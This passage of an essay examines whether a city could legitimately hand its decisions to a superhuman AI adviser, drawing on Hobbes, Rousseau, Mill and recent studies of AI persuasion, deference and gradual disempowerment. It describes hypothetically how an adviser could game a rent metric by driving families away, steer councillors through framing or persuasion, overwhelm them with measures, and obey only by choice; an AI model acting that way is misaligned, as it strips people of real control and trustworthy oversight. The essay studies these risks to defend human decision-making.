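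An AI guardian might never reach that point if adulthood meant deciding as well as the guardian, because people might never catch up. But societies normally treat a girl as an adult once she's old enough to manage her own life tolerably well, and they don't give an ordinary plumber a guardian just because someone else is cleverer. By that standard the city's residents are already adults, however brilliant the adviser is.

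Adults could still fall below the standard if the world became much harder to manage. People who can run a household today might be helpless in a market where every seller used a superintelligent negotiator. They might then need a guardian for some purposes, as many people already need a lawyer. Past judgments of this kind give reason for caution. Mill thought that whole peoples were unready to govern themselves, and the rulers who decided when a colony was ready would lose power once they decided that it was.

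Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, is supposed to have said that if we're lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. According to Parekh, Musk feared in 2015 that people would become an AI's pet Labrador and has now come to accept it. A well-kept Labrador has a good life and doesn't miss voting because it doesn't know what voting is, whereas the resident knows what the council used to do. A pet's owner also decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when to have it put down, and even a kind owner may take their own convenience into account. The comparison shows that a ward can be happy, but it makes guardianship look worse.

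Retirement is the most favourable comparison for life under a benevolent AI guardian, since many people enjoy life more after they stop working. It is good evidence that adults can live well without being economically useful. But retired people keep their say. They still vote, often at higher rates than the young, and they can sell the house or go back to work.

Someone in a strict care home, where the staff decide when she eats and sleeps, is closer to being a ward, and technology can make her more or less like one. A Gresham College lecture (2026) describes a home system that a team at Swansea University designed with older people. It gave them data about how they used their own homes, in forms such as heatmaps and AI-generated stories, so that they could interpret it themselves, rather than watching them for signs of decline and alerting somebody else. A very capable AI could treat a whole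 city either way.

### Whether the wards' contentment is evidence

Asking wards whether they have lost anything may not reveal the answer, as Williamson's story shows. The scientist who created the humanoids tries to destroy them and fails. The humanoids then operate on his brain, and he wakes up delighted with them. His friend, who has watched this happen, quickly assures the humanoids that he is happy too, apparently to avoid the same operation.

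No benevolent guardian would do that, but any guardian that runs the schools will affect what people grow up wanting. Mill expected a good despot's subjects to have their minds formed by their situation and to consent to it. Contentment is evidence that a life is going well only if people would be less content if their lives were going badly. Suppose an observer thinks a ward's life is equally likely to be good or to lack something important, and the ward then says she is content. The figures below are invented.

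| | Says so if her life is good | Says so if something important is missing | Chance that her life is good, once she has said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardian leaves her wishes alone | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| The guardian has shaped her wishes | 95% | 90% | 51% |

In the second row, the observer learns almost nothing from her answer. A complaint would be more informative, because if she said she was unhappy despite the shaping, the chance that her life was good would fall to one in three. So anyone studying a society of wards should pay more attention to the few who complain than to the majority who say they are satisfied.

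One objection is that contentment is itself a good life, whatever its source, and not just evidence of one. If so, a guardian could serve its wards equally well by building larger flats or by teaching them to like small ones, and the teaching would cost less. Most people would feel cheated by the second policy if they discovered it. That reaction suggests that they want their wishes satisfied, not just adjusted, though a guardian good enough at adjusting wishes could prevent the reaction too.

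A better objection is that everyone's wishes are shaped by something. People who grew up in a democracy learned at school to value voting, and perhaps Zhou refuses to consent only because of that. If the wards' contentment is worthless as evidence because it was shaped, then present-day attachment to self-government should be worthless as evidence too. But the two cases differ in degree. Citizens of a democracy can read its critics, visit countries that work differently and argue with their teachers, and no single person designed their whole education to make them accept one ruler. Under Tegmark's protector god, people couldn't question the arrangement, because they wouldn't know about it.

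Surveys taken now can record what people want before any guardian has influenced them, but the respondents have never lived under one and may be wrong about what it would be like. They also can't say what grandchildren who might grow up with one would want. Teslo reports a survey in which Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies present as success, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a poll in which a large majority turned down a carefree life as well-kept pets.

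People therefore lack experience of the arrangement if asked beforehand and may have lost their independence if asked afterwards. The city could reduce both problems by giving the adviser full control of housing for ten years while a neighbouring city kept its council. Residents could move between the two, and researchers from the neighbouring city would interview them. If people under the adviser still ran their choirs, followed public affairs and chose to stay, Mill's prediction would look doubtful. A resident who agreed with Kant could accept all these findings and still object that nobody had the right to treat her as a child.

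## Whether a people can authorise its own replacement as decider

The resident who refuses to be treated as a child has a weaker complaint if her city chose to be ruled by the adviser. Suppose 60% of the adults vote in a fair referendum to give the adviser every housing decision permanently. The residents govern themselves in that vote, but they never decide anything about housing again. One could call the referendum an act of self-government or the end of it, and philosophers disagreed about such votes long before anyone could propose an AI ruler.

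### A people that votes to obey

Thomas Hobbes, who wrote during England's civil wars, thought that people could give up self-rule and would be wise to do so. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines each person telling every other, "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself" to a ruler, provided that the others do the same. Everything the ruler does then counts as each person's own act, so a rebel whom the ruler executes counts as having punished himself. Hobbes infers that the ruler can't wrong the people, since nobody can wrong himself, and that they can't change rulers without the current ruler's permission. The agreement also binds those who voted against it.

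Authorship in Hobbes's sense involves citizens much less than the joint authorship that Lovett and Zuehl describe. If the adviser fined a landlord, Hobbes would say the landlord had fined himself, even though none of the landlord's intentions shaped the rule he broke. Hobbes accepts this because he thinks that without such a ruler people would each act on their own judgment and end up at war. A city with a working council doesn't have to choose between such a ruler and war.

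The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that if one man can make himself a slave, a whole people can give itself to a king. In *The Social Contract*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau asks what the people would get in return, since kings live off their subjects. This reply is weak against an AI adviser that builds homes and lowers rents. Rousseau makes a better argument in the chapter *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*. He grants that a people can want what its ruler wants today, but says it can't promise to want whatever he wants tomorrow, because it is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future. By this argument, residents who voted for the adviser because they liked its present code haven't willed the code it will write in twenty years.

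Rousseau concludes that a people that promises simply to obey "dissolves itself". Hobbes agrees, writing in *De Cive* (1642) that once a people has transferred its power to a monarch, it is no longer one person but a "rude multitude". So both would say that the referendum ended the people as a body that decides, but they disagree about whether the result stands. Hobbes thinks the new ruler owes the people nothing, because the body to which he might have owed something no longer exists. Rousseau thinks no law can bind the people that made it, so the word "permanently" on the ballot would have no force.

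In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion for a more practical reason. He argues that one reason to leave people's voluntary choices alone is that a choice is evidence of what suits the person who makes it. A man who sells himself into slavery makes no further choices, so his remaining a slave is no evidence that slavery suits him. "It is not freedom," Mill writes, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Likewise, if residents could dismiss the adviser every four years and never did, that would be some evidence that it served them well, but their staying under it after a permanent handover would not be.

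People make some choices they can't undo, such as having a child, and Mill admits that ordinary life requires many limits on freedom. Under his argument, the residents may still put the adviser in charge, but no one may hold them to that decision after they change their minds.

Mill's man who sells himself into slavery gives up only his own freedom, whereas the 60% would also give up the other 40%'s say in public decisions. Rousseau asks how a hundred men who want a master get the right to vote on behalf of ten who don't. He answers that majority rule rests on an earlier unanimous agreement, and adds that the more serious the question, the closer to unanimous the vote should be. By that standard, a 60% vote might be enough to adopt a housing code, but it looks far too small to end the residents' power to make one.

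### Whether electing representatives is already a handover

Bentham's Bulldog argues that a handover is less strange than it sounds, because voters already hand power to the representatives they elect. The comparison holds in some respects, since most residents have never written any of the housing code and the council can pass one that most of them dislike, but it fails in others.

| | Elected council | AI adviser after a permanent handover |
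|---|---|---|
| Who writes the laws | A few people whom the voters chose | An AI that the voters chose |
| Expertise | Councillors usually know more about policy than voters do | The adviser knows far more |
| Term | Ends on a fixed date | Never ends |
| Removal | Voters can replace the councillors | Voters can only ask the adviser to leave |
| Living under the laws | Councillors pay the city's taxes and live on its streets | The adviser pays no rent and can't lose a home |

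The city could partly repair the comparison by giving the adviser a four-year term and letting rival companies' AIs stand against it, so that voters kept the power to remove it. It would be harder to make an AI live under its own laws. Human lawmakers don't fully meet this condition either, since a councillor who owns a house has little to fear from a bad rent law. But councillors as a group share more of the consequences with residents than any AI would.

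Rousseau would attack the comparison by denying that people who elect representatives to make their laws govern themselves. He thought the English were free only while they were electing members of Parliament, and slaves as soon as they had finished. If he was right, Bentham's Bulldog has shown that the residents gave up self-rule before the adviser arrived, which is no reason to give up more. Rousseau did let a people appoint officers to carry out its laws, but he wanted regular assemblies to open with votes on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the hands of those now in charge. Under such a system, the adviser could inspect buildings, but the residents themselves would have to approve every law it drafted.

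### Power that people can take back

Hobbes saw that a people's power to recall a ruler depends on the details of the appointment. In *De Cive*, he describes four ways to appoint a monarch for a limited time, and compares the people to a king who leaves a deputy in charge while he sleeps.

| What the people arrange | The sleeping king | Who really holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| No later meeting | Never wakes | The ruler, who may name a successor |
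| A meeting after the ruler's death | Wakes at a set time | The people, though the ruler uses it meanwhile |
| Meetings during the ruler's term | Is awake throughout | The people, who can dismiss the ruler early |
| Meetings only when the ruler allows them | Can wake only if the deputy agrees | The ruler |

The legal process that Bentham's Bulldog proposes for taking power back from AI would therefore protect the residents only if they could start it without the AI's permission. Like the king who cannot wake without his deputy's permission, they would be unable to take power back on their own if the AI decided when they were ready.

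Democracies already delegate much power in ways they can undo. A legislature may let a central bank set interest rates, though few legislators could do the bank's job. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this works because the legislature can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. Legislators can see whether prices are rising, and can hire economists who don't work for the bank. A superintelligent AI might understand the legislature much better than the legislature understood the AI.

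Rost tests rule by such an AI against six requirements, including accountability and freedom from domination, and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, but the other two arise because people couldn't follow the AI's reasons and would always be far less capable than it. Checks that constrain a central bank independently would also tend to fail together, since all depend on people's ability to oversee the ruler. Rost therefore requires that identifiable human institutions have the power to override the AI, and that overriding it not demand abilities they lack.

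Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, is more hopeful about existing law. Like AI advisers, government agencies know more than the legislatures that create them and may drift from their original goals, so administrative law has developed rules about what a legislature may delegate and how to control an agency. Those rules could be a good model for governing an adviser that is somewhat better than the council. If Rost is right, they will work less well as the gap between adviser and council grows.

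People can also lose a power that the law still gives them. Mill warned in *On Liberty* about a state whose bureaucracy employed all the ablest people. He wrote that the Russian tsar could send any official to Siberia but couldn't govern without the officials or against their will. In such a country even a revolution changes little, because nobody else can do the officials' work.

The city could reach this point without anyone choosing it. Suppose it employs 40 planners and needs at least 12 to write a housing code. After the handover, 10% of those remaining leave each year and the city hires no replacements. After *n* years it has

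40 × 0.9ⁿ

planners, which falls below 12 in the twelfth year. The residents may still have a legal right to dismiss the adviser, but they can't write a code without an AI. They could appoint a different one, and so keep a choice of rulers, but they couldn't go back to ruling themselves. Hobbes has no such case among his four. The king wakes on the appointed day and finds that he has forgotten how to govern.

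A city that lets an AI adviser write its code could keep that decision reversible by continuing to train planners and letting them write the code for one district. That district's code would probably be worse than the adviser's, and its tenants would have to live with it so that everyone else could reverse their decision. The adviser might reduce this burden by training new planners quickly, but the city would then depend on the adviser to train the people who would replace it.

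### What voters have to know

Slater approaches the referendum through the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elections with lotteries. Each area of policy, such as farming or taxes, would go to a separate legislature of about 300 people drawn at random. Members would serve three years and consult experts. A company would gain little by bribing someone with one vote in 300 on a single subject. Guerrero argues that such bodies could follow the public's values more closely than elected politicians do, and govern better.

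Slater extends this argument to the AI he calls Landru. If responsiveness and good governance should determine how a society makes its laws, and Landru does better on both, then Landru should make them. It could take account of everyone's views and adjust policy immediately, while people drawn by lot would need months to learn their subject. Guerrero doesn't claim that only responsiveness and good governance matter, and Slater uses the extension to argue that something else matters too. He thinks the public would no longer authorise the laws if either Landru or people drawn by lot made them.

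Landru came to power by referendum, so Slater has to explain why one vote isn't enough. He considers a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, and grants that if this were enough, rule by AI would be acceptable. He doesn't say how often people must vote, but he argues that autonomy describes how a society runs over a long period, so the public needs more than an occasional say. The loss of competence is another reason to doubt that a vote every fifty years is enough, since the city above would almost certainly have no planners left by the first one.

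Slater also requires that voters be sufficiently informed. He follows the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that autonomous people are responsible for the shape of their lives. People can't be responsible in this way for a policy if they know nothing about it or the reasons for it. If nobody can find out why Landru prefers one policy to another, the public can't authorise its policies, even by voting for them. Slater would accept explanations that only some people could follow, as long as those people could explain them to everyone else.

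Most elections would fail a strict version of this requirement, since many voters know little about the policies they vote for. Slater asks for less, and allows that in some contexts the public may need only to indicate a general direction. A city that told the adviser to keep rents level, heard its reasons and voted every few years on whether to continue might well meet his standard. A permanent handover wouldn't, because residents can study the adviser's record before the referendum, but nobody can tell them the reasons for laws it hasn't written yet.

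### People who come later

Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* that even if adults could give away their own liberty, they couldn't give away their children's. An arbitrary ruler would be legitimate only if each generation were free to accept or reject the ruler, and the ruler's power would then no longer be arbitrary. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) applies a similar principle to software. It argues that a decision is not fully legitimate if it prevents people from contesting it later, and that governments hold digital systems in trust for future publics as well as the present one.

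The referendum's majority would disappear quite soon. Suppose the city's adults are aged 18 to 78, with equal numbers at every age, and that they all voted, with 60% of each age group in favour. If nobody moves in or out, the share of adults who voted for the handover falls by one percentage point a year, reaching half after ten years and zero after sixty.

Every lasting law outlives its supporters. Americans obey a constitution whose drafters died two centuries ago. Rousseau argued that old laws keep their authority because the people could repeal them and don't. His argument applies to a housing code from 1950, but not to a handover of public decisions to AI if nobody can repeal it.

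Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AI with leaving it to future generations, who will also have different values. But a permanent handover to AI would take power from those generations.

Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that the risk of an irreversible mistake favours human rule. Humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and it isn't obvious that starting with human rule and perhaps handing over to AI later is safer than the reverse. Human rule can indeed do permanent harm, since families whom the council fails may never recover what they lost. But a council that waits can still hand over power next year, whereas residents who have handed it over can get it back only if the AI lets them or they have kept the means to force its return.

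### Votes for AIs

AI could also come to make most decisions without a referendum on a handover, if humans adopted Bentham's Bulldog's proposal to give digital minds votes and those minds came to outnumber humans. Bentham's Bulldog thinks liberal principles support the proposal, because the minds would have interests of their own. On this view, AIs would join the people, as women did when they won the vote, rather than replace it.

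A vote of the residents couldn't neutrally settle whether the city should admit the AIs. If only humans voted, the AIs could object that others had decided their status. If the AIs voted too, the city would already have admitted them. Rousseau noticed the general problem when he replied to Grotius that we should ask what made a people a people before asking how it gives itself to a king.

Having interests isn't normally enough to earn a vote. Children and foreigners living downwind of a power station have interests, but they can't normally vote. Hobbes observed that someone can act for a hospital or a bridge, though neither can authorise anyone, and that guardians can act for children until they reach the age of reason. A city unsure about its AIs could appoint people to speak for them. That would be a reasonable start, but an AI that can out-argue every councillor is hardly in a child's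 position, and human guardians might neglect it.

A more practical difficulty is that AIs can be copied. Suppose a city with 100,000 human voters gives the vote to 1,000 AIs, and their number doubles every month. After seven months there are 128,000 AIs, and they outnumber the humans. If the copies think alike, whoever decides how many to make can decide the election. The city could count all copies of one AI as a single voter, but copies that had lived separate lives for years would have a fair claim to separate votes.

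Even if AIs deserve votes, that alone would not entitle the AI adviser to write the housing code. It would get one vote, like the cleaner and the landlord, and would have to win office like anyone else. Humans would keep their votes but might be outvoted every time, like the Catholics in Arneson's example of Northern Ireland. They would have the same reason as those Catholics to want rights that no majority could take away.

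## Whether human decisions beside superhuman AI can be more than a formality

Suppose the residents vote down the permanent handover. The council still debates and passes every housing code, and the AI adviser, though now better than any human at every part of the job, only drafts and recommends. Officially, the residents govern themselves, but the council's decision would be a formality if the same code would have taken effect whatever the councillors thought of it.

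A city council could lose real control over its decisions to an AI adviser without anyone breaking a law or seizing power. Councillors might be unable to follow the adviser's reasons, or might find it wiser to accept its judgment than to use their own. The adviser might steer them by how it presents the options, or send them more measures than they could read. Other cities might do so well without human approval that this one felt forced to copy them.

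### When people can't follow the reasons

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't understand even if they saw all of it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limits. Outsiders could have examined COMPAS, a fairly simple statistical model, if its developer hadn't claimed it as a trade secret. But people might see all of a superhuman adviser's reasoning and still not understand it. Rost expects this to be normal, because an AI that reasoned only in ways people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth consulting.

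Human review of a superhuman AI's work seems to be more than a formality for some decisions, because an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. No councillor could devise the best timetable for 5,000 bus trips, but a clerk can confirm that a proposed timetable never puts one driver on two buses at once. The claim that a housing code will lower rents in ten years is harder to check because it is a forecast.

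The council could judge the adviser by its record, as legislators judge a central bank by inflation. Rost sees two difficulties. The council would have to estimate what would have happened under a different code, which gets harder as the adviser changes more of the city at once. It would also have to choose what to measure. If it chose average rent, the adviser could lower the average by having small flats built while large families moved away. The adviser may be the only one who fully understands what the average leaves out, and the council would then need the adviser's help to design the test of the adviser's performance. Residents would still notice that their neighbours had gone, so the difficulty is greatest with harms that are slow or that fall on people nobody asks.

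### When deference becomes the sensible policy

Even councillors who understood the adviser's reasons might be wise to follow its advice over their own judgment. Suppose the adviser is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions and the council on 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, they would disagree on 206, with the adviser right on 198 of those and the council on 8. Councillors who disagree with the adviser should therefore conclude that they have a 96% chance of being wrong. The same reasoning applies at every later vote, so a conscientious council could end up deferring every time.

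Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* considers the argument that if an AI reliably judged better, refusing to defer to it on personal and moral choices could look like negligence. The essay rejects this argument on the grounds that a good life consists partly in making choices and learning from the bad ones, so even perfect results would leave people undeveloped if someone else had chosen them. This is a good reply for a teenager choosing a career, but a weaker one for a councillor, because the mistakes she learns from harm other people.

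People also defer to AI when it isn't sensible. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice couldn't count as sensible delegation. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

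It helped a little when Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for right answers and charged them for wrong ones. People asked the AI less often and got more questions right, but they still rarely said "I don't know". AI advice discouraged that answer just as strongly when it appeared on the screen unrequested, as it might in a councillor's briefing. With money at stake, people who saw unrequested advice declined to answer 7% of the questions, while those who saw no advice declined 39%.

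Marcoccia and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied how accurate an AI was. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites a finding that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A council that liked the adviser's code might therefore not notice that the argument for it was bad.

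### When the AI frames the options

An adviser can also influence a vote by how it frames the question. More employees end up in a pension plan if their employer enrols them unless they opt out than if they have to opt in, although they have the same choices either way. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, warns that AI could extend such nudges to almost every decision and give people "autocomplete for life". But he also argues that framing effects are less common than popular books suggest. Many choices come out much the same however they are worded, and one reanalysis found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

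The evidence that AI can change minds by arguing is better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model did, and for the newer GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. These figures imply that a conversation shifted opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale and a message by about seven. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions.

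Participants in most such studies are paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of them got a version that spent the next eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used the ordinary assistant and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them.

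| What the chatbot did | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Raised basic income in passing over eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Gave a favourable view of social media to people paid to discuss it | 0.168 |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 |

The stealthy version moved opinion by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, while the open argument moved it by 21. The stealthy assistant had few chances to persuade. Even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people assigned to this assistant never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

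This is reassuring about ordinary voters who use AI to plan holidays, but much less so about the council, which has to discuss housing with its housing adviser. The social media test in the middle row is closer to the council's position, because people had to discuss the subject and the chatbot gave them slanted information without disclosing the slant. Some of the effect remained three weeks later.

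None of these experiments involved superhuman AI, and some of their findings are more likely to apply to it than others. Marcoccia and colleagues used an AI that was almost always wrong, so their accuracy figures can't be used to predict how people would do with an adviser that is almost always right. Their finding that people stop asking whether they know enough to answer probably still applies, since a good record would give councillors more reason to defer. A more persuasive AI should have a larger effect on people who must talk to it, though nobody knows how much larger. It may have little additional effect on people who never raise the subject with it.

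The experiments also tested people one at a time. Councillors have rivals who gain by exposing a bad argument, staff who check figures, and months to change their minds. These safeguards may protect them from an adviser with ordinary powers of persuasion, but would protect them less if the rivals and staff all consulted the same adviser.

### When there is too much to decide

AI can draft laws much faster than people can discuss them. Suppose an assembly sits for 1,500 hours a year and gives each measure two hours. If AI drafts 50,000 measures that year, the assembly can consider only 750 of them, or 1.5%. Dividing its time equally among all of them would give each one 108 seconds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that AI's work in the economy will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee.

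The assembly could study 750 measures picked at random. If 1% of all measures had a serious flaw that members could recognise, the chance of the sample missing every flawed one would be 0.99⁷⁵⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Once members had found a flaw, engineers could correct the system that produced it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* presents this as an advantage of using one or a few AI systems to decide individual cases. Overturning one biased official's ruling does little to improve the decisions of thousands of other officials, whereas correcting a central system improves all its later rulings. However, sampling is a poor defence against a single disastrous measure, because there is a 98.5% chance that the sample won't include it.

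Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, suggests that AI agents could attend local government meetings for people who don't have time to go. An agent that knew a night-shift nurse's views could speak for her, or could just tell her when the council was about to discuss her street. Alerts alone would give her more influence than she has now, but if the agent also argued and voted for her every week, she might not know what she had supposedly decided.

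Some decisions also happen too quickly for any meeting. Kulveit and colleagues mention financial markets that could move too fast for human participants. A housing code doesn't have this problem, and the assembly could limit itself to passing 750 measures a year, but it would then go without whatever good any further measures would have done.

### When groups that wait fall behind

Refusing to defer to AI is harder when rivals defer to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that don't, and states to face similar pressure from other states. Even a modest disadvantage is enough to create this pressure. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 3% a year because it waits for human approval while the other grows by 6%, the second will be twice as large after about 24 years.

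Caputo also expects strong pressure to replace human decision-makers once AI does better for people than they know how to do for themselves. Competition may force employers to let go of staff they would rather keep, and armed forces will fear falling behind. But he points out that some of the pressure would exist even without rivals. If an AI ran a welfare programme or the Federal Reserve better than officials did, keeping the officials would mean accepting worse results.

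Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle. In roon's view, organisations, whatever their original goal, end up speeding AI along and giving more of themselves to it. This is an insider's impression and probably fits AI companies better than it fits city councils.

Kulveit and colleagues call the overall process gradual disempowerment. They argue that it could happen without any AI plotting or seizing power, and even if every AI did what its users asked. Like Ball and Teslo, they think much of people's bargaining power comes from being needed. They give the example of states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxpayers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be just as unresponsive.

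Elections might continue under these conditions, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant. An oversight board might need another AI to check the answers. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a remedy in one area can cause harm in another. Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would protect people from poverty, but it would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

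The oil comparison supports this argument only in part. Norway has great oil wealth and remains a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it doesn't fully test the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while it still needed many human colleagues, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The argument is therefore more convincing about the existence of pressure on human decision-making than about its eventual outcome.

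### The dilemma

Suppose the council resists these pressures and goes on voting. If it accepts nearly everything the adviser recommends, its votes seem to make little difference, because the city would have had much the same laws without them. Its votes clearly affect the laws if it often rejects the advice, but then families live with worse results.

Rejecting only bad advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance, would solve the council's problem, but councillors who know much less than their adviser mostly can't do it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) discusses a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Doctors may manage this with a program whose mistakes they can recognise. Like the clerk who reviews a nearly perfect system, the councillors may reverse more good recommendations than bad ones.

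### An unused power to reject

A council that passes 199 of 200 drafts might still be in control, depending on whether the result would have been different if the council had wanted something else. Imagine two councils with that record. Councillors in the first read the drafts and would refuse any code that allowed building on the playing fields, so the adviser has learned not to propose one. That council determines what happens to the playing fields without ever voting on them. Councillors in the second sign whatever arrives, so they determine nothing.

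A power can also be lost through disuse. No British monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708, and hardly anyone thinks the monarch controls British law. The city could test its council by occasionally slipping in a draft that plainly served aims the council had rejected. If councillors passed most of these drafts, their approval would be a formality. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays.

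The council also has to be able to enforce a rejection. Rost, who requires that people be able to override a governing AI, compares such an AI to a Roman dictator. In 458 BC the Senate gave Cincinnatus full power to deal with an emergency, and he resigned after sixteen days. The people around him expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. An AI far more capable than everyone around it might obey the council only because it chose to. For that kind of AI, the number of drafts the council rejects matters less than whether anyone could enforce a rejection.

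### Understanding aims without methods

Another answer is that people can author a decision without understanding the technical details behind it. A patient with cancer can choose between surgery that will probably cure her but may damage her voice and a drug that is safer but less reliable. She needs to know what each treatment is likely to do to her, and to choose according to what she cares about, but she doesn't need to know how the drug works. In the same way, councillors who can't follow the adviser's economics can still choose between moving 1,200 households and losing a park.

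This also weakens the dilemma. If the council turns down the cheapest plan because it cares more about keeping people in their homes, it has told the adviser what to aim for rather than failed to recognise good advice. The choice may still harm people, and someone who thinks there is a right answer about aims can say the council got it wrong. But if the council's choice of aims had shaped the adviser's plans, it could accept nearly all of them without being idle.

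This answer fits Lovett and Zuehl's account of joint authorship, which requires that people's intentions bring about the result. The answer's weakness is that the council learns about the trade-offs from the adviser. The city could ask a rival company's AI to describe the same plans, much as a patient can ask a second doctor who trained at a different hospital and gains nothing from agreeing with the first. Councillors would know to investigate if the two descriptions differed, but the AIs might still share a mistake even if their descriptions matched.

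Some trade-offs may also be impossible to explain in terms people understand, perhaps because they involve effects on the city that no one has a word for yet. Nobody knows how common these would be. Housing decisions probably involve fewer of them than decisions on many other subjects, since people understand what losing a home means.

### Better judges

AI might also make the councillors better at judging its advice. Koralus wants AI to ask people questions that help them reason, as Socrates did, instead of steering them towards an answer. He presents this as a way out of a dilemma for individuals, who may be unable to cope with a complicated world if they refuse AI's help but may stop ruling themselves if they let it frame their choices. Such an adviser might ask a councillor which families she had in mind when she called a code fair, and what she would think if her own family were one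 of the others.

So far the evidence is discouraging. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that talking to an AI corrected people's beliefs but didn't make them lastingly better at spotting new false claims without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. Calculators and search engines had caused no such decline. The paper's favoured explanation is that a calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the reasoning to the student, while generative AI can do both.

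The students' losses varied with their age and with supervision, so the way people use AI seems to matter. An adviser that made councillors state their own view before it gave one might do better than a chatbot that supplies homework answers. The councillors would still be far behind a superhuman adviser, but they wouldn't need to catch up if their job was to choose aims and understand trade-offs, so this answer works best as support for the previous one. If their job was to find errors in the adviser's forecasts, even extensive questioning probably wouldn't make them good enough.

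### Whether anything short of a handover is stable

Mowshowitz thinks that every proposed alternative to a handover, except not building superintelligence, either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and he says it would be very good if someone found a better plan.

Whether human rule with an AI adviser is "worse" than a handover depends partly on how much self-government is worth, but whether it is "unstable" doesn't depend on anyone's values. If councils that deliberate lose residents and businesses to cities that don't, deliberation will become rarer even if everyone values it. Competition is the best evidence for Mowshowitz's claim, because a council that decides to read more carefully still can't control what its rivals do. Slower development or an agreement among rivals would ease that pressure. Teslo told a reporter that some people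 building AI would like an outside force to stop them, because they feel unable to stop on their own.

Rost allows that several AIs checking one another might avoid some of the failures he finds in rule by a single AI. He also allows that better tools for reading an AI's reasoning could remove the legitimacy problem if the reasoning is merely hidden. He suggests restricting such an AI to matters where people can judge the outcome for themselves.

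Both of them are discussing AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. If an adviser were only somewhat better than the council at housing, councillors could still question it, compare its plans with a rival's and do without it for a year, so their decisions could be much more than a formality. Each improvement to the adviser would weaken the council's position, but would probably be popular because it would lower rents.

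## What laws protect and which institutions could keep the decision with people

A council that wants to keep making decisions as its AI adviser improves could ask its lawyers whether any law already protects its role. Most oversight rules exist to catch mistakes, so the lawyers could look for any that would still serve a purpose if the AI never made one.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) would do very little to protect self-government. It requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act counts programs that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, so Article 14 would cover an AI's rulings on rent subsidies, but the list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing laws. Lawmakers came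 closer to protecting self-government in one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding by themselves. They wrote that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", and they made no exception for an AI that judges better.

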